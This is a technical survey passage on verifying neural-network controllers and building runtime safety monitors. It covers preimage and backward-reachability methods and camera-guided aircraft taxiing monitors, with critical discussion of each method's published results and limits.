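| Model racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 29 min |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

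The figures are averages over three runs, and some vary widely between runs. The speed-up is large on every task. Apart from the racing car, where the gradient search produced no certificate, the certified set grows noticeably only for the robot arm. For the pole on a cart, the set is slightly smaller, which Clement and colleagues attribute to nonlinear dynamics producing curved boundaries that boxes fit badly. The largest system has six variables, barely more than a grid can handle, and the methods that handle 80 dimensions offer no comparable proof.

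Clement and colleagues also used the certificate to protect a model racing car. At each step, the software predicted where the normal controller's command would take the car and switched to the backup controller if that state was outside C. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the normal controller collided every time, the backup controller alone collided four times, and the two together never collided. Five runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The car also completed a lap around six obstacles on a real track.

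The proof does not fully explain these results. It applies to a neural network model of the car under the backup controller, and assumes that this model matches the real dynamics exactly throughout C. The model also keeps the width of the free corridor constant, but the width changes when obstacles appear. The software brakes whenever the predicted state falls outside C, and braking was not part of the verified backup controller, so some of the avoided collisions may be due to the brakes.

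## Neural network controllers: computing preimages with certified bounds

Clement and colleagues used their boxes only to find training examples, so a misplaced box cost them time but not safety. A monitor that compares the estimated state with a computed set has less room for error. It has to know whether the set certainly contains all the dangerous states or certainly contains nothing else, and both are hard to prove when the controller is itself a neural network. If the controller g reads the true state, the map to invert is

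F(x) = f(x, g(x)).

Researchers call a system with a neural network controller a neural feedback loop. Even when the dynamics f are linear, the network bends the preimage and can break it into pieces. Since the network determines the command in every state, the sets researchers compute for these systems are versions of B_now, the states from which the present controller causes a violation.

### A small network inverted by hand

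Most methods are for networks of ReLU units. A unit is active if its input is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. The activation pattern is the set of active units. For a fixed pattern, the network is a linear map, whose preimages are easy to compute.

Suppose a controller has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and outputs u = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). If any command u ≥ 1 leads to a violation, each activation pattern contributes one flat-sided piece, or polytope, to the preimage.

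| Active units | Output u | Inputs with u ≥ 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 3.5 |
| only the unit for x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
| only the unit for x₂ | x₂ | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 1 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | none | 0 |

The preimage is the union of three polytopes. It covers 7.5 of the 16 units of area in the input square and has a dent at the lower left. The smallest box around it is the entire square, so a method that describes the preimage by a single box would not rule out any inputs in the square.

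A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. The number that occur depends on the number of inputs. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit switches on or off where the input crosses a line, and 400 lines divide the plane into at most 80,201 regions, one for each pattern. With 17 inputs, the limit for 400 units is above 10²⁹. With 400 inputs, as in an image of 20 × 20 pixels, all 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) patterns can occur.

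### The complexity of the exact problem

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input in a permitted set to an output in a forbidden set is NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network. But a method that efficiently decided every such case could also be used to solve every other problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

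The proof translates logical formulas into networks. An input of 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". For the clause "a or b or not c", the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up the results for all m clauses of a formula gives m exactly when the whole formula is true. A program that can tell whether the network ever outputs m can therefore tell whether the formula can be satisfied, a standard NP-complete problem.

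*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) shows that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, because this translation preserves the number of solutions. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes counting as a harder version of a problem that is already challenging for small networks. Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P.

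A program can always invert a ReLU network by going through all its activation patterns, whereas reachability is undecidable for some other systems. These hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to invert, but they make it very unlikely that anyone will find a fast exact method for all networks.

### Linear relaxation and splitting

Approximate methods replace each unit with linear bounds, a step called linear relaxation. For z between −2 and 2,

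z/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1.

In the small network, adding the bounds for both units gives

(x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ u ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2.

Where the lower bound is at least 1, u is too, so the inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 form an inner approximation. u can reach 1 only where the upper bound is at least 1, so the inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ −2 form an outer approximation. Splitting the square at x₁ = 0 improves both approximations, because the unit for x₁ is then exactly linear on each side.

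| Regions | Area of inner set | True area | Area of outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | 2 | 7.5 | 14 |
| split at x₁ = 0 | 4 | 7.5 | 11 |
| split at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The last row is exact, but its four regions are the four activation patterns, so full accuracy again requires enumerating every pattern. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines relaxation and splitting in an "anytime" method, which improves its approximation step by step and can stop at any point. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) note that one run of PREMAP gives either an inner or an outer set, and they present a method that computes both together. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) speeds up PREMAP and applies it to convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

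Some methods give only a statistical guarantee. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) use an ensemble of random decision trees to propose regions, which they refine by sampling. With high confidence, the final regions contain few inputs outside the preimage and cover most of it. That is enough for finding training examples, but in a monitor the remaining error could cause missed alarms.

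### One box per time step

A controller acts repeatedly, so a monitor needs the preimage over several steps. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, go back one step at a time and enclose the result in a box. For linear dynamics, each step has three parts:

1. The program ignores the network and assumes only that the command stays within its physical limits. For each state variable, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest value from which some permitted command reaches the target. The results form a box.
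2. Within this box, the program uses CROWN to bound the network's command between two linear functions of the state.
3. It solves two linear programs per variable again, with the command restricted to the range between these functions. The result is a smaller box that contains every state from which the network steers the system into the target.

This box is an outer approximation, so it certifies only that states outside it do not reach the current target in one step. The box then becomes the target for the next step back.

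The error has two sources. The box in part 1 can be large, and as *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) warns, relaxing a network over a large region can give loose bounds. Boxes also add error even without a network. Suppose the dynamics turn the state by 45 degrees in each step and the target is a square of area 1. Its preimage is the same square turned by 45 degrees, but the smallest upright box around it has an area of 2. The box around that box's preimage has an area of 4, and after ten steps the area is 1,024, although the true preimage is then an upright square of area 1.

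A program that keeps the equations for all ten steps and draws a box only at the end would find that square exactly. For this reason, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) include the constraints of all later steps in each linear program in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. The programs get larger with every step, and the relaxation of the network still adds error.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which gives much tighter sets than the box method. The paper compares INVPROP with a refined version of the box method on a double integrator, a standard test system in which the controller sets an object's acceleration. Both methods traced the states that lead to an obstacle up to ten steps back. The approximation ratio, which would be 1 for an exact set, was 1.46 for INVPROP and about 4,021 for the box method.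 INVPROP took 18 seconds and the box method took 43. INVPROP computes only outer approximations. It handled networks with up to 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs in other tests, but the system in this comparison has only two state variables.

### States that may and states that must reach the target

Under disturbances, one state can have many successors, so a target's preimage can be defined in more than one way. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish two sets. The may-reach set contains the states from which at least one possible disturbance takes the system into the target, and the must-reach set contains those from which every possible disturbance does. For the car braking fully from 20 m/s on a wet road, the may-reach set extends to 40 m from the obstacle and the must-reach set to 33.3 m.

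Each set can prove one kind of property if the approximation errs in the right direction:

- To prove that a system avoids the unsafe set, engineers compute an outer approximation of the unsafe set's may-reach set for every step up to the horizon. If no initial state is in any of them, no disturbance can cause a violation within that time.
- To prove that a system reaches a goal, they compute an inner approximation of the goal's must-reach set. If it contains all initial states, every run reaches the goal.

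*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), an earlier short paper by the same researchers, defines the preimage only as the must-reach set, even for unsafe sets. Under that definition, a state would count as harmless if one gust would cause a collision from it but another would not.

When the target is the unsafe set, a monitor can use an outer approximation of the may-reach set to rule out an alarm and an inner approximation of the must-reach set to confirm one.

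Akinwande and colleagues compute outer sets for nonlinear dynamics by enclosing the dynamics between flat-sided bounds and encoding the ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 for an inactive unit and 1 for an active one. A solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable, which gives a box. The method then bounds the dynamics again within this box, where the bounds are tighter, and solves again. It stops when a round shrinks the box by less than about 1%, or after ten rounds.

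They compared this method with HyBReach-MILP, the nonlinear method of Rober, Katz and colleagues, on a cart (TORA), a simple car model (the unicycle) and an aircraft that controls its orientation. The table gives the volume of the outer set five steps back from the unsafe set, for the middle of three controller sizes.

| System | State variables | HyBReach-MILP: volume | Time | Repeated refinement: volume | Time |
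|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 0.139 | 1 s | 0.041 | 5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1,700 | 83 min | 42 | 2 min |
| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 373,000 | 32 min | 125 | 18 min |

The unicycle's two-minute computation is a favourable case, since the smaller and larger controllers took around half an hour. The improvement over the earlier method is large partly because HyBReach-MILP often hit the time limit before it had tightened its bounds. The volumes also do not measure how close the new sets are to the true ones, which nobody has computed for these systems.

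The most successful method for computing inner sets samples states from the outer set, keeps those that certainly reach the goal, and fits a box among them. A forward calculation then has to confirm that every state in the box reaches the goal. This took about two minutes for the unicycle and 95 minutes for the aircraft.

Backward analysis takes more computation than forward analysis, so Akinwande and colleagues use it only for the last few steps of a proof. For the unicycle, they calculate forward from the initial states for 47 steps and backward from the unsafe set for three. With the medium controller, this method took 260 seconds to prove that the car avoids the unsafe set. A purely forward proof took 1,158 seconds, but it also covered the goal. For the aircraft, proving both properties took longer with the combined method than with forward analysis alone. The forward part is of little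 use to a monitor because it covers only runs that begin in the chosen initial states. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) also consider reachability methods for network controllers limited in high dimensions and over long horizons.

### BernBRS: bounding, contracting and splitting

Albool and Shoukry work with networks that use polynomials in Bernstein form instead of ReLU units. On a given interval, such a polynomial is a weighted average of a few coefficients, with nonnegative weights that depend on the input and add up to 1. Its value therefore lies between the smallest and largest coefficients. On the interval from −1 to 1, the polynomial z² has the coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which bound it between −1 and 1. From 0 to 1, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, and the bounds are exact.

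BernBRS starts with a box of inputs and a target, such as all outputs no greater than h. In the forward pass, it computes the range of every unit layer by layer and encloses each polynomial between two parallel lines, computed directly from its coefficients. For z² between 0 and 1, the lines are z − 0.5 and z. For z² between 0 and 0.5, they are 0.5z − 0.125 and 0.5z, so halving the interval reduces the gap to a quarter.

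Substituting these lines through all layers gives two linear functions of the input, L(x) and U(x), that enclose the output. The gap between them is

δ = Σ |Λⱼ| βⱼ, summed over all units j,

where βⱼ is the gap between the two lines for unit j and Λⱼ measures how strongly the bounds on the output depend on that unit. If U(x) ≤ h throughout a region, the region belongs to the inner set. If L(x) > h throughout, BernBRS discards it. Anything else is undecided.

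The program then uses the target to shrink an undecided region. Suppose the output is 2a + b, where a and b are the outputs of two units and lie between 0 and 1, and the target requires an output of at most 1. Since b is at least 0, a can be at most 0.5. If the polynomial that produces a is increasing, this also limits the unit's input. BernBRS finds the input limit by repeated halving and rounds it outward so that no valid input is lost. It repeats this process back to the network's inputs. The lines fit more tightly in the smaller region, so the forward pass is worth repeating.

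If the region is still undecided, BernBRS splits it where this should reduce δ most. Halving the range of unit j removes about three quarters of its contribution |Λⱼ|βⱼ. Halving the range of an input reduces the contributions of all the units that depend on it. Splitting an input is usually better when there are few inputs, but when there are many, each has only a small effect and splitting units works better.

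Cutting a unit's range in half achieves little in a network with many inputs, because the unit sums so many values that extreme totals are rare. With 1,024 inputs, the values within four standard deviations of the mean typically take up about 9% of a first-layer unit's possible range but account for almost all of the input volume. BernBRS therefore restricts several influential units to such central intervals at once and puts the rare extremes into separate regions. This creates at most 2p + 1 regions for p units, compared with 3ᵖ if it used every combination of low, central and high intervals.

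The sets are valid whenever the program stops, but stopping early leaves some of the volume undecided. The worst-case running time is still exponential.

### How much BernBRS decides

Albool and Shoukry first ran BernBRS 859 times on random networks with two inputs, for which they could compute the true preimage on a fine grid. They found no point on the wrong side of either set.

They then tested it on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each run covered a box around one test image, within which every brightness value could change slightly (by up to 8/255 of the full scale in the runs below). They chose the target so that about half of the box belonged to the true preimage. One type of network had limits on the steepness of its activation functions, and the other had certified training, which penalises bad worst-case outputs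 over a small box. The table shows networks with four hidden layers. The undecided share is calculated from the two published ratios, assuming the true share is exactly one half.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Inner volume ÷ true volume | True volume ÷ outer volume | Undecided share of box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | limited slopes | 0.11 million | 0.63 | 0.72 | 38% | 16 s |
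| Digits | limited slopes | 1.17 million | 0.48 | 0.63 | 56% | 73 s |
| Traffic signs | limited slopes | 2.33 million | 0.37 | 0.64 | 59% | 137 s |
| Traffic signs | certified training | 2.33 million | 0.06 | 0.54 | 90% | 126 s |
| Photographs | certified training | 2.31 million | 0.02 | 0.51 | 98% | 88 s |

For the largest networks with certified training, BernBRS certified almost nothing within its budget. Albool and Shoukry's own adaptation of the CROWN-based box method to Bernstein networks did worse in about the same time. Its inner set was empty in all 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP or PREMAP, which are for ReLU networks, so how it compares with the better existing methods is unknown.

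### A falling robot and a sentence classifier

Half-Cheetah is a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and six motor commands. A Bernstein network with 128 hidden units controls it. In 50 runs the robot fell over eight times, and Albool and Shoukry traced five of the falls back by up to 20 steps, or one second. They wanted to find the states near the logged one from which the robot would pitch forward by at least 1 radian, about 57 degrees, at the time of the fall.

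The simulator's dynamics are too complicated to invert, so they replaced each step with a linear approximation around a path that starts from a logged state. They then merged the controller and the approximated dynamics into one network, which has 40 layers for 20 steps. The 200 runs took 12.4 hours in total on a graphics processor, an average of under four minutes each. In every run, the certified sets agreed with 20,000 sampled states of the merged network.

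The problem has seventeen variables, far more than the six in the FABRIC tests, but it is made easier by linear dynamics and by limiting each run to a box around one logged state, with a pitch range of ±0.16 radians, for example. The certificates apply only to the merged network. The real simulation can diverge from the approximation when a foot touches the ground earlier or later than the approximation assumes. For one of the five falls, the approximation's reference path strayed from the logged states by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the narrower box Albool and Shoukry used. They used the simulator to replay states with a certified fall, but do not report how many of these replays ended in a fall.

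The other case uses TinyBERT, a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network, the student, to imitate TinyBERT's last block and classifier. The student agrees with TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences. In each of 43 sentences, they let the 312 numbers representing one word vary and computed which values keep the classification unchanged. The permitted ranges contained 6,321 real words in total. BernBRS certified 6,320 of them for the student, and TinyBERT kept its classification for all 6,321.

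This is good evidence that the student resembles TinyBERT on these words, but it is a weak test of the certificates. No word in the test changed the classification, so a rule that accepts every word within the range would have done just as well. Albool and Shoukry state that their certificates do not apply to TinyBERT itself or to the original robot simulation.

### Using the sets in a monitor

Minutes or hours of computing are acceptable before deployment, because the monitor only looks up the stored sets during operation. If M⁻¹(y) is a box and the outer approximation is a list of boxes, the monitor can check the alarm rule M⁻¹(y) ∩ B ≠ ∅ just by comparing interval endpoints, since two boxes intersect exactly when their ranges overlap in every variable.

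This works for systems with a few state variables. For a robot with 17 variables, a monitor would need sets covering every state the robot might be in, not just those near five falls. If that range is ten times as wide as one box in every variable, covering it takes 10¹⁷ boxes. The sets are also specific to one controller, so engineers have to recompute them whenever they retrain the network.

A more serious limitation is that the controllers in these closed-loop studies act on the true state. In the Half-Cheetah runs, the size of the box reflects possible sensor errors only at the start. With perfect perception, B_now for the car approaching an obstacle shrinks to B_best, so a monitor that uses this set would raise its alarm too late in fog.

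Engineers could include perception errors the way DaRePC does in its forward calculation, by letting the controller receive any observation in M(x) at every step. The may-reach set would then contain every state from which some permitted sequence of readings leads to a violation. If M(x) is a box with edges that depend linearly on x, this adds only a few inequalities to each program, but none of these studies uses this approach.

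The monitor would still need a contract even if these methods were used to invert the perception network. The network's preimage is a set of images, most of which no camera would ever record, but the monitor needs the positions and speeds at which the vehicle could receive one of those images. These methods cannot compute those positions and speeds from the images, because they have no formula to bound for how the scene, the light and the camera produce an image.

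## Aircraft taxiing by camera: training a monitor on failures found offline

A flight simulator can render the camera image for any position on a runway, even without a formula for the camera. Gupta and colleagues use a simulator to find in advance the positions from which a camera-guided aircraft will leave the runway, then train a network to recognise the images the camera records there. During operation, this monitor takes one image and outputs the probability that the aircraft will leave the runway. It needs neither the aircraft's position nor a perception contract.

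### The taxiing task

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that has to follow the runway centreline at v = 5 m/s. Its state has three variables: the offset from the centreline (p_x), the distance along the runway (p_y) and the heading error (θ). A network called TaxiNet estimates the offset and the heading error from the image of a camera on the right wing. With p̂_x and θ̂ for the two estimates, the controller sets the turn rate to

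u = tan(−0.74 p̂_x − 0.44 θ̂),

and the aircraft moves according to

dp_x/dt = v sin θ, dp_y/dt = v cos θ, dθ/dt = u.

The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane. The main test runway is at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, and its unsafe set contains all states with an offset of 10 m or more.

### Computing the tube from rendered images

The tube here is B_now, the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway under its present controller. The grid method for computing the value function requires the controller's command only at the grid points, so rendered images are enough. At each point, the program renders the image, runs TaxiNet on it and passes the estimates to the controller. The solver then works backward from the unsafe set over a horizon of eight seconds, or 40 m of taxiing.

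The grid has 101 points per variable, about a million in total. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, which introduced the method, reports that the whole computation took 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Simulating a run from every grid point would have taken an estimated 67.5 days, because each run needs a new image at every time step, whereas the solver uses one image per grid point and reuses the results of neighbouring points. The grid points are 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, so the tube is an approximation and can miss errors that occur only between grid points.

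The tube revealed that from some positions to the right of the centreline, TaxiNet mistakes a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the controller steers the aircraft toward it and off the runway. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one such case. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It also did so from the same position at night, because the marking was too dark to see. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the centreline instead, and the aircraft failed only at night.

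### From the tube to a classifier

The computation is far too slow to run while the aircraft is moving, and it requires a simulation of the exact runway and lighting. Gupta and colleagues therefore use the tubes only to label training images. They computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of runway (Grant County, Atlanta or Eielson in Alaska), time (9 a.m. or 9 p.m.) and sky (clear or overcast). In each environment, they drew 20,000 random states, rendered an image from each and labelled it a failure if the state was inside that environment's tube. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier, on the resulting 240,000 images in about an hour.

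The classifier handles both backward steps together. It learns whether images like the one it is given tend to come from inside the tube, without working out which states could have produced that image. It can also infer the lighting from the image, so it does not need to be told which environment's tube applies. For example, it learned that an image that signals a failure by day can be harmless at night on runways where centreline lights help TaxiNet.

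The researchers tested the classifier at 5 p.m., a time absent from the training data, on the three training runways and on two new ones, at Newark and San Francisco. Recall, the share of failure images that the classifier flags, ranged from 90.3% to 97.4%. Accuracy, the share of all images that it labels correctly, ranged from 89.7% to 98.2%. Both were lowest at San Francisco.

On average, the classifier missed about one failure image in 15. A single miss matters little if the classifier flags the next image, a fraction of a second later. Many of the misses were close to the edge of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. A more serious case was a test runway whose yellow lines caused errors in TaxiNet. None of the training runways had such lines, and the classifier did not predict these failures well. Such a feature can stay in view for many frames, and the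 classifier may miss the failure in every one.

### Why estimation errors are the wrong label

Gupta and colleagues compared their labels with ones based on TaxiNet's estimation error, and gave two starting states where the labels differ. From one, the error is above the threshold but the aircraft stays on the runway, while from the other, the error is small but the aircraft leaves the runway. They found similar mismatches at other error thresholds.

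A large estimation error can be harmless under this control law. Suppose TaxiNet always estimates a position 3 m too far to the left. The controller steers until the estimated offset is zero, so the aircraft settles 3 m to the right of the centreline, well inside the 10 m limit. A monitor trained to detect estimation errors above 2 m would still raise an alarm at every image.

An aircraft can also fail without any estimation error. If it is 9.5 m from the centreline and points outward at 28 degrees, it leaves the runway in about 0.2 seconds, however accurate its position estimate. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures* also computed the tube for a perfect network. It was smaller than the actual network's tube but not empty, and a monitor of perception errors is not designed to flag the states in it.

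Unfamiliarity is no better as a label. An out-of-distribution detector trained on daytime images would probably flag the dark runway at night and pass the sunlit one with the misleading marking. Both judgments would be wrong from the position described above. The researchers tested a related method, an ensemble of five TaxiNet versions that flags an image when they disagree. All five were confidently wrong in one corner of the state space, and near the middle they disagreed although the aircraft was safe.

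In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) added a detector called SCOD, which measures how unusual an input is for a trained network. SCOD matched the tube better than the ensemble or the estimation errors did, but still missed many failures in the left half of the state space.

These comparisons are maps of labels over the state space. Neither paper gives the recall or accuracy of a monitor trained on estimation errors, so we don't know how much worse it would perform.

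### Slowing down after an alarm

Each time the classifier flags an image, the fallback reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s while TaxiNet keeps steering. In two simulated runs, one starting near the edge and one near a misleading marking, the fallback kept the aircraft on the runway, which it left when the fallback was not used.

For one test case at Grant County, the fallback shrank the tube from 25.75% to 18.24% of the state space, so about 71% of the original volume remains unsafe. An earlier version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues gave a considerably larger reduction, from 28.23% to 16.86%. The classifier slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles per second, which the researchers consider acceptable. They do not report how much longer the aircraft takes to taxi.

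The fallback brakes gently. At 25 images per second, continuous alarms slow the aircraft at 0.25 m/s², so it needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s, and it is still moving at 3 m/s after eight seconds. Part of the improvement may come from the eight-second horizon. With continuous braking the aircraft covers 32 m in that time instead of 40 m, so some departures from the runway may happen too late to count.

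The aircraft model may also overstate how well the fallback works. In the model, turn rate does not depend on speed, so slowing down makes turns tighter. A real aircraft that steers with its nose wheel turns more slowly at lower speed, and its path for a given wheel angle stays about the same. On such an aircraft, the fallback would help mainly if the aircraft stopped before the edge, or if the additional images led TaxiNet to correct its estimate.

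### Choosing the alarm threshold

The first classifier had no guarantee on how many failures it misses. Chakraborty and colleagues add one by adjusting the alarm threshold, the predicted probability of failure at which the monitor raises an alarm. They set aside 40,000 images for calibration and use only those from states inside the tube. They choose the threshold so that 99.5% of these failure images reach or exceed it, with a small correction for the finite sample. The monitor then catches a new failure image from the same distribution with a probability of at least 99.5%.

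The resulting threshold is 0.019, so the monitor raises an alarm even if the classifier's estimated probability of failure is only 2%. With the usual threshold of 0.5, that estimate would have to be at least 50%. The lower threshold is closer to the alarm rule, under which a single compatible state in the tube is enough to raise an alarm.

The table compares the calibrated monitor with the first classifier at 5 p.m. or in the evening. All values are averages over clear and overcast skies.

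| Runway | In training data | First classifier: recall | Accuracy | Calibrated monitor: recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 91.9% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 92.7% |
| Atlanta | yes | 96.7% | 98.1% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| Eielson | yes | 93.5% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Newark | no | 95.3% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| San Francisco | no | 90.5% | 90.2% | 99.9% | 71.2% |

The comparison is not exact, because Chakraborty and colleagues also changed how they compute the tubes and trained a new classifier. Even with the threshold at 0.5, the new classifier's average recall was 98.0%.

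Higher recall came with more false alarms. In San Francisco, the monitor caught almost every failure image, but it also raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all images. With this fallback, an aircraft there might slow to a crawl unnecessarily.

Recall was below 99.5% in five of the ten combinations of runway and sky. Chakraborty and colleagues had expected this, because the calibration images included neither the evening nor the two new runways. Adding images from the test environments raised average recall to 99.5% and lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 87.3%. But labelling those images requires the tube for the new environment, which the monitor is meant to make unnecessary.

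The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. DeepReach approximates the new tubes, and the researchers did not correct them with Lin and Bansal's sampling procedure. If the learned tube leaves out a dangerous state, the monitor learns to treat the image from that state as safe, and this miss does not count against the 99.5%.

### More environments, larger states and real images

Chakraborty and colleagues used DeepReach to compute a single tube per runway that covers morning, evening and night, with clear and overcast skies. The network takes time of day and cloud cover as two additional inputs. The computation took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 19 for a grid, so the reduction is modest at this size. A single network for all five runways did not train stably because the runways looked too different.

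Rendering images makes grid computations even slower for larger systems. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures* also studied an indoor robot with five state variables. Even with a coarser grid, the computation took 6.5 days, six of them spent rendering images and running the network. The camera-guided landing system has six variables. At the taxiing study's rate, rendering images for a grid with 101 points per variable would take more than 700 years. Even DeepReach needed images from about a million sampled states for the taxiing aircraft.

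The training data can include only failures that the simulator produces. All the published tests use X-Plane images, so they do not show how the classifier would perform on a real runway with worn paint or puddles, or with a dirty camera lens. Chakraborty and colleagues note that real measurements could replace the simulated ones, but collecting them would be expensive and would require putting an aircraft into dangerous positions.

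They also used the failure images to retrain TaxiNet. One round reduced the volume of the tube by 20%. In Atlanta, TaxiNet's average error fell by 10%. But the aircraft failed from some previously safe positions, and it still failed where another runway merged from the right. Retraining also makes the monitor's labels outdated.

### SYSAI and R2U2: safety boundaries and temporal checks

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, monitor a similar taxiing system without computing a tube. They combine SYSAI, which analyses simulated runs before deployment, with R2U2, which checks signals on board.

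SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) starts the simulator with a chosen offset and heading, and records the largest offset during the run. It fits regression trees to the results, then chooses further starting points mainly near the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. This gives a map of safe starting conditions. With a permitted offset of 40 feet (12.2 m), about half of the runs succeeded, and starting to the left of the centreline worked much better than starting to the right. The tubes for TaxiNet have the same asymmetry, which *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures* traces to the camera on the right wing.

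The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier were too dark for a network trained on bright ones, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues, by contrast, found that the evening shadow had little effect on TaxiNet.

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit) uses the results of this analysis to check conditions over time. For example, it can allow the heading estimate to stay outside ±10 degrees for up to two seconds, but raise an alarm if this lasts longer or happens more than three times within 20 seconds. Another rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees does not fall to 8 degrees within nine seconds. These rules use the history of the run, which the image classifier does not use.

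The timing needs care because an aircraft moving at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees drifts almost 8 m sideways in nine seconds, most of the way from the centreline to the edge at Grant County.

A more basic weakness is that the offset and heading in these rules are the network's own estimates. If the network misidentifies a side marking as the centreline, its estimated offset may stay small and keep shrinking as the aircraft leaves the runway, and every check on those two values would pass. He et al. allow for other inputs, such as redundant sensors, but leave GPS and runway maps to a more realistic study.

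Their treatment of a dirty lens avoids this problem. They placed a black square at different positions in the image and used SYSAI to find where it made the aircraft fail. Dirt was harmless in many places but risky near the horizon and the front wheel. On board, a conventional program locates the dirt, and the monitor compares its position with the map of risky regions. The monitor raises an alarm only if the dirt covers a risky region for long enough. Control then passes to a simpler method such as dead reckoning, or the aircraft stops and contacts an operator.

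Like the failure classifier, this monitor judges an image by its effect on the aircraft, but it covers only one kind of fault, which the engineers had to anticipate. The results, which He and colleagues describe as initial, don't include rates of missed or false alarms, so nobody can yet say which monitor works better.

### Deriving what perception must satisfy

Both of these monitors depend on simulated images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead analyses only the controller and the dynamics, without images, to work out which outputs of the perception module would keep the aircraft safe.

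To do this, they model the system as a machine with a finite number of states. For the taxiing aircraft, the safety limits are 8 m of offset and 35 degrees of heading error. In one version, the model divides the offset and the heading error into three ranges each, which gives nine cells. After checking that the system is safe with perfect perception, the algorithm allows the perception module to report any cell at any time and proceeds as follows:

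1. It adds an error state, which the machine enters when the aircraft exceeds a limit.
2. It works backward from the error state and marks every state from which the machine can get there without another report from perception. In those states, no report can prevent the violation.
3. It merges all runs that look the same to an observer. If any of the merged runs leads to an error, the algorithm treats all of them as errors.
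4. It forbids the sequences that lead to an error and permits everything else.

The result is the weakest assumption, meaning it forbids no more than safety requires. If the assumption covers both the true states and the reports, the system is safe exactly when the perception module satisfies it. The second step computes a preimage of the violation, as the reachability methods do, but on a model small enough to search completely.

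In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu gives the example of an aircraft 2.7 to 8 m to one side of the centreline, with a heading error of more than 11.66 degrees on the same side. The assumption permits three of the nine possible reports: the correct cell, the correct heading range with an offset near the centreline, and the correct offset range with a heading error near zero. The perception module may therefore wrongly report either value as near zero, but not both. Engineers can use such conditions as requirements when they train and test a network.

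Like a perception contract, this condition refers to the true state, so a monitor cannot check it at run time. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also derive an assumption about the sequence of reports alone. This assumption is stricter because it forbids a sequence if any run compatible with that sequence ends in an error. But the guarantee holds for the modelled system however wrong the network is, even on images unlike any in its training data.

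This works because the reports determine the commands. The monitor starts from a known position and tracks where the commands would take the modelled aircraft, in effect by dead reckoning. It could catch an aircraft that follows the wrong marking, because the commands would lead off the runway. But it depends entirely on the model, and a gust of wind or a slipping tyre can move the real aircraft away from its modelled position. If the model allows for such disturbances, the range of possible positions grows with every step and alarms become frequent; otherwise, the guarantee no longer covers the real aircraft.

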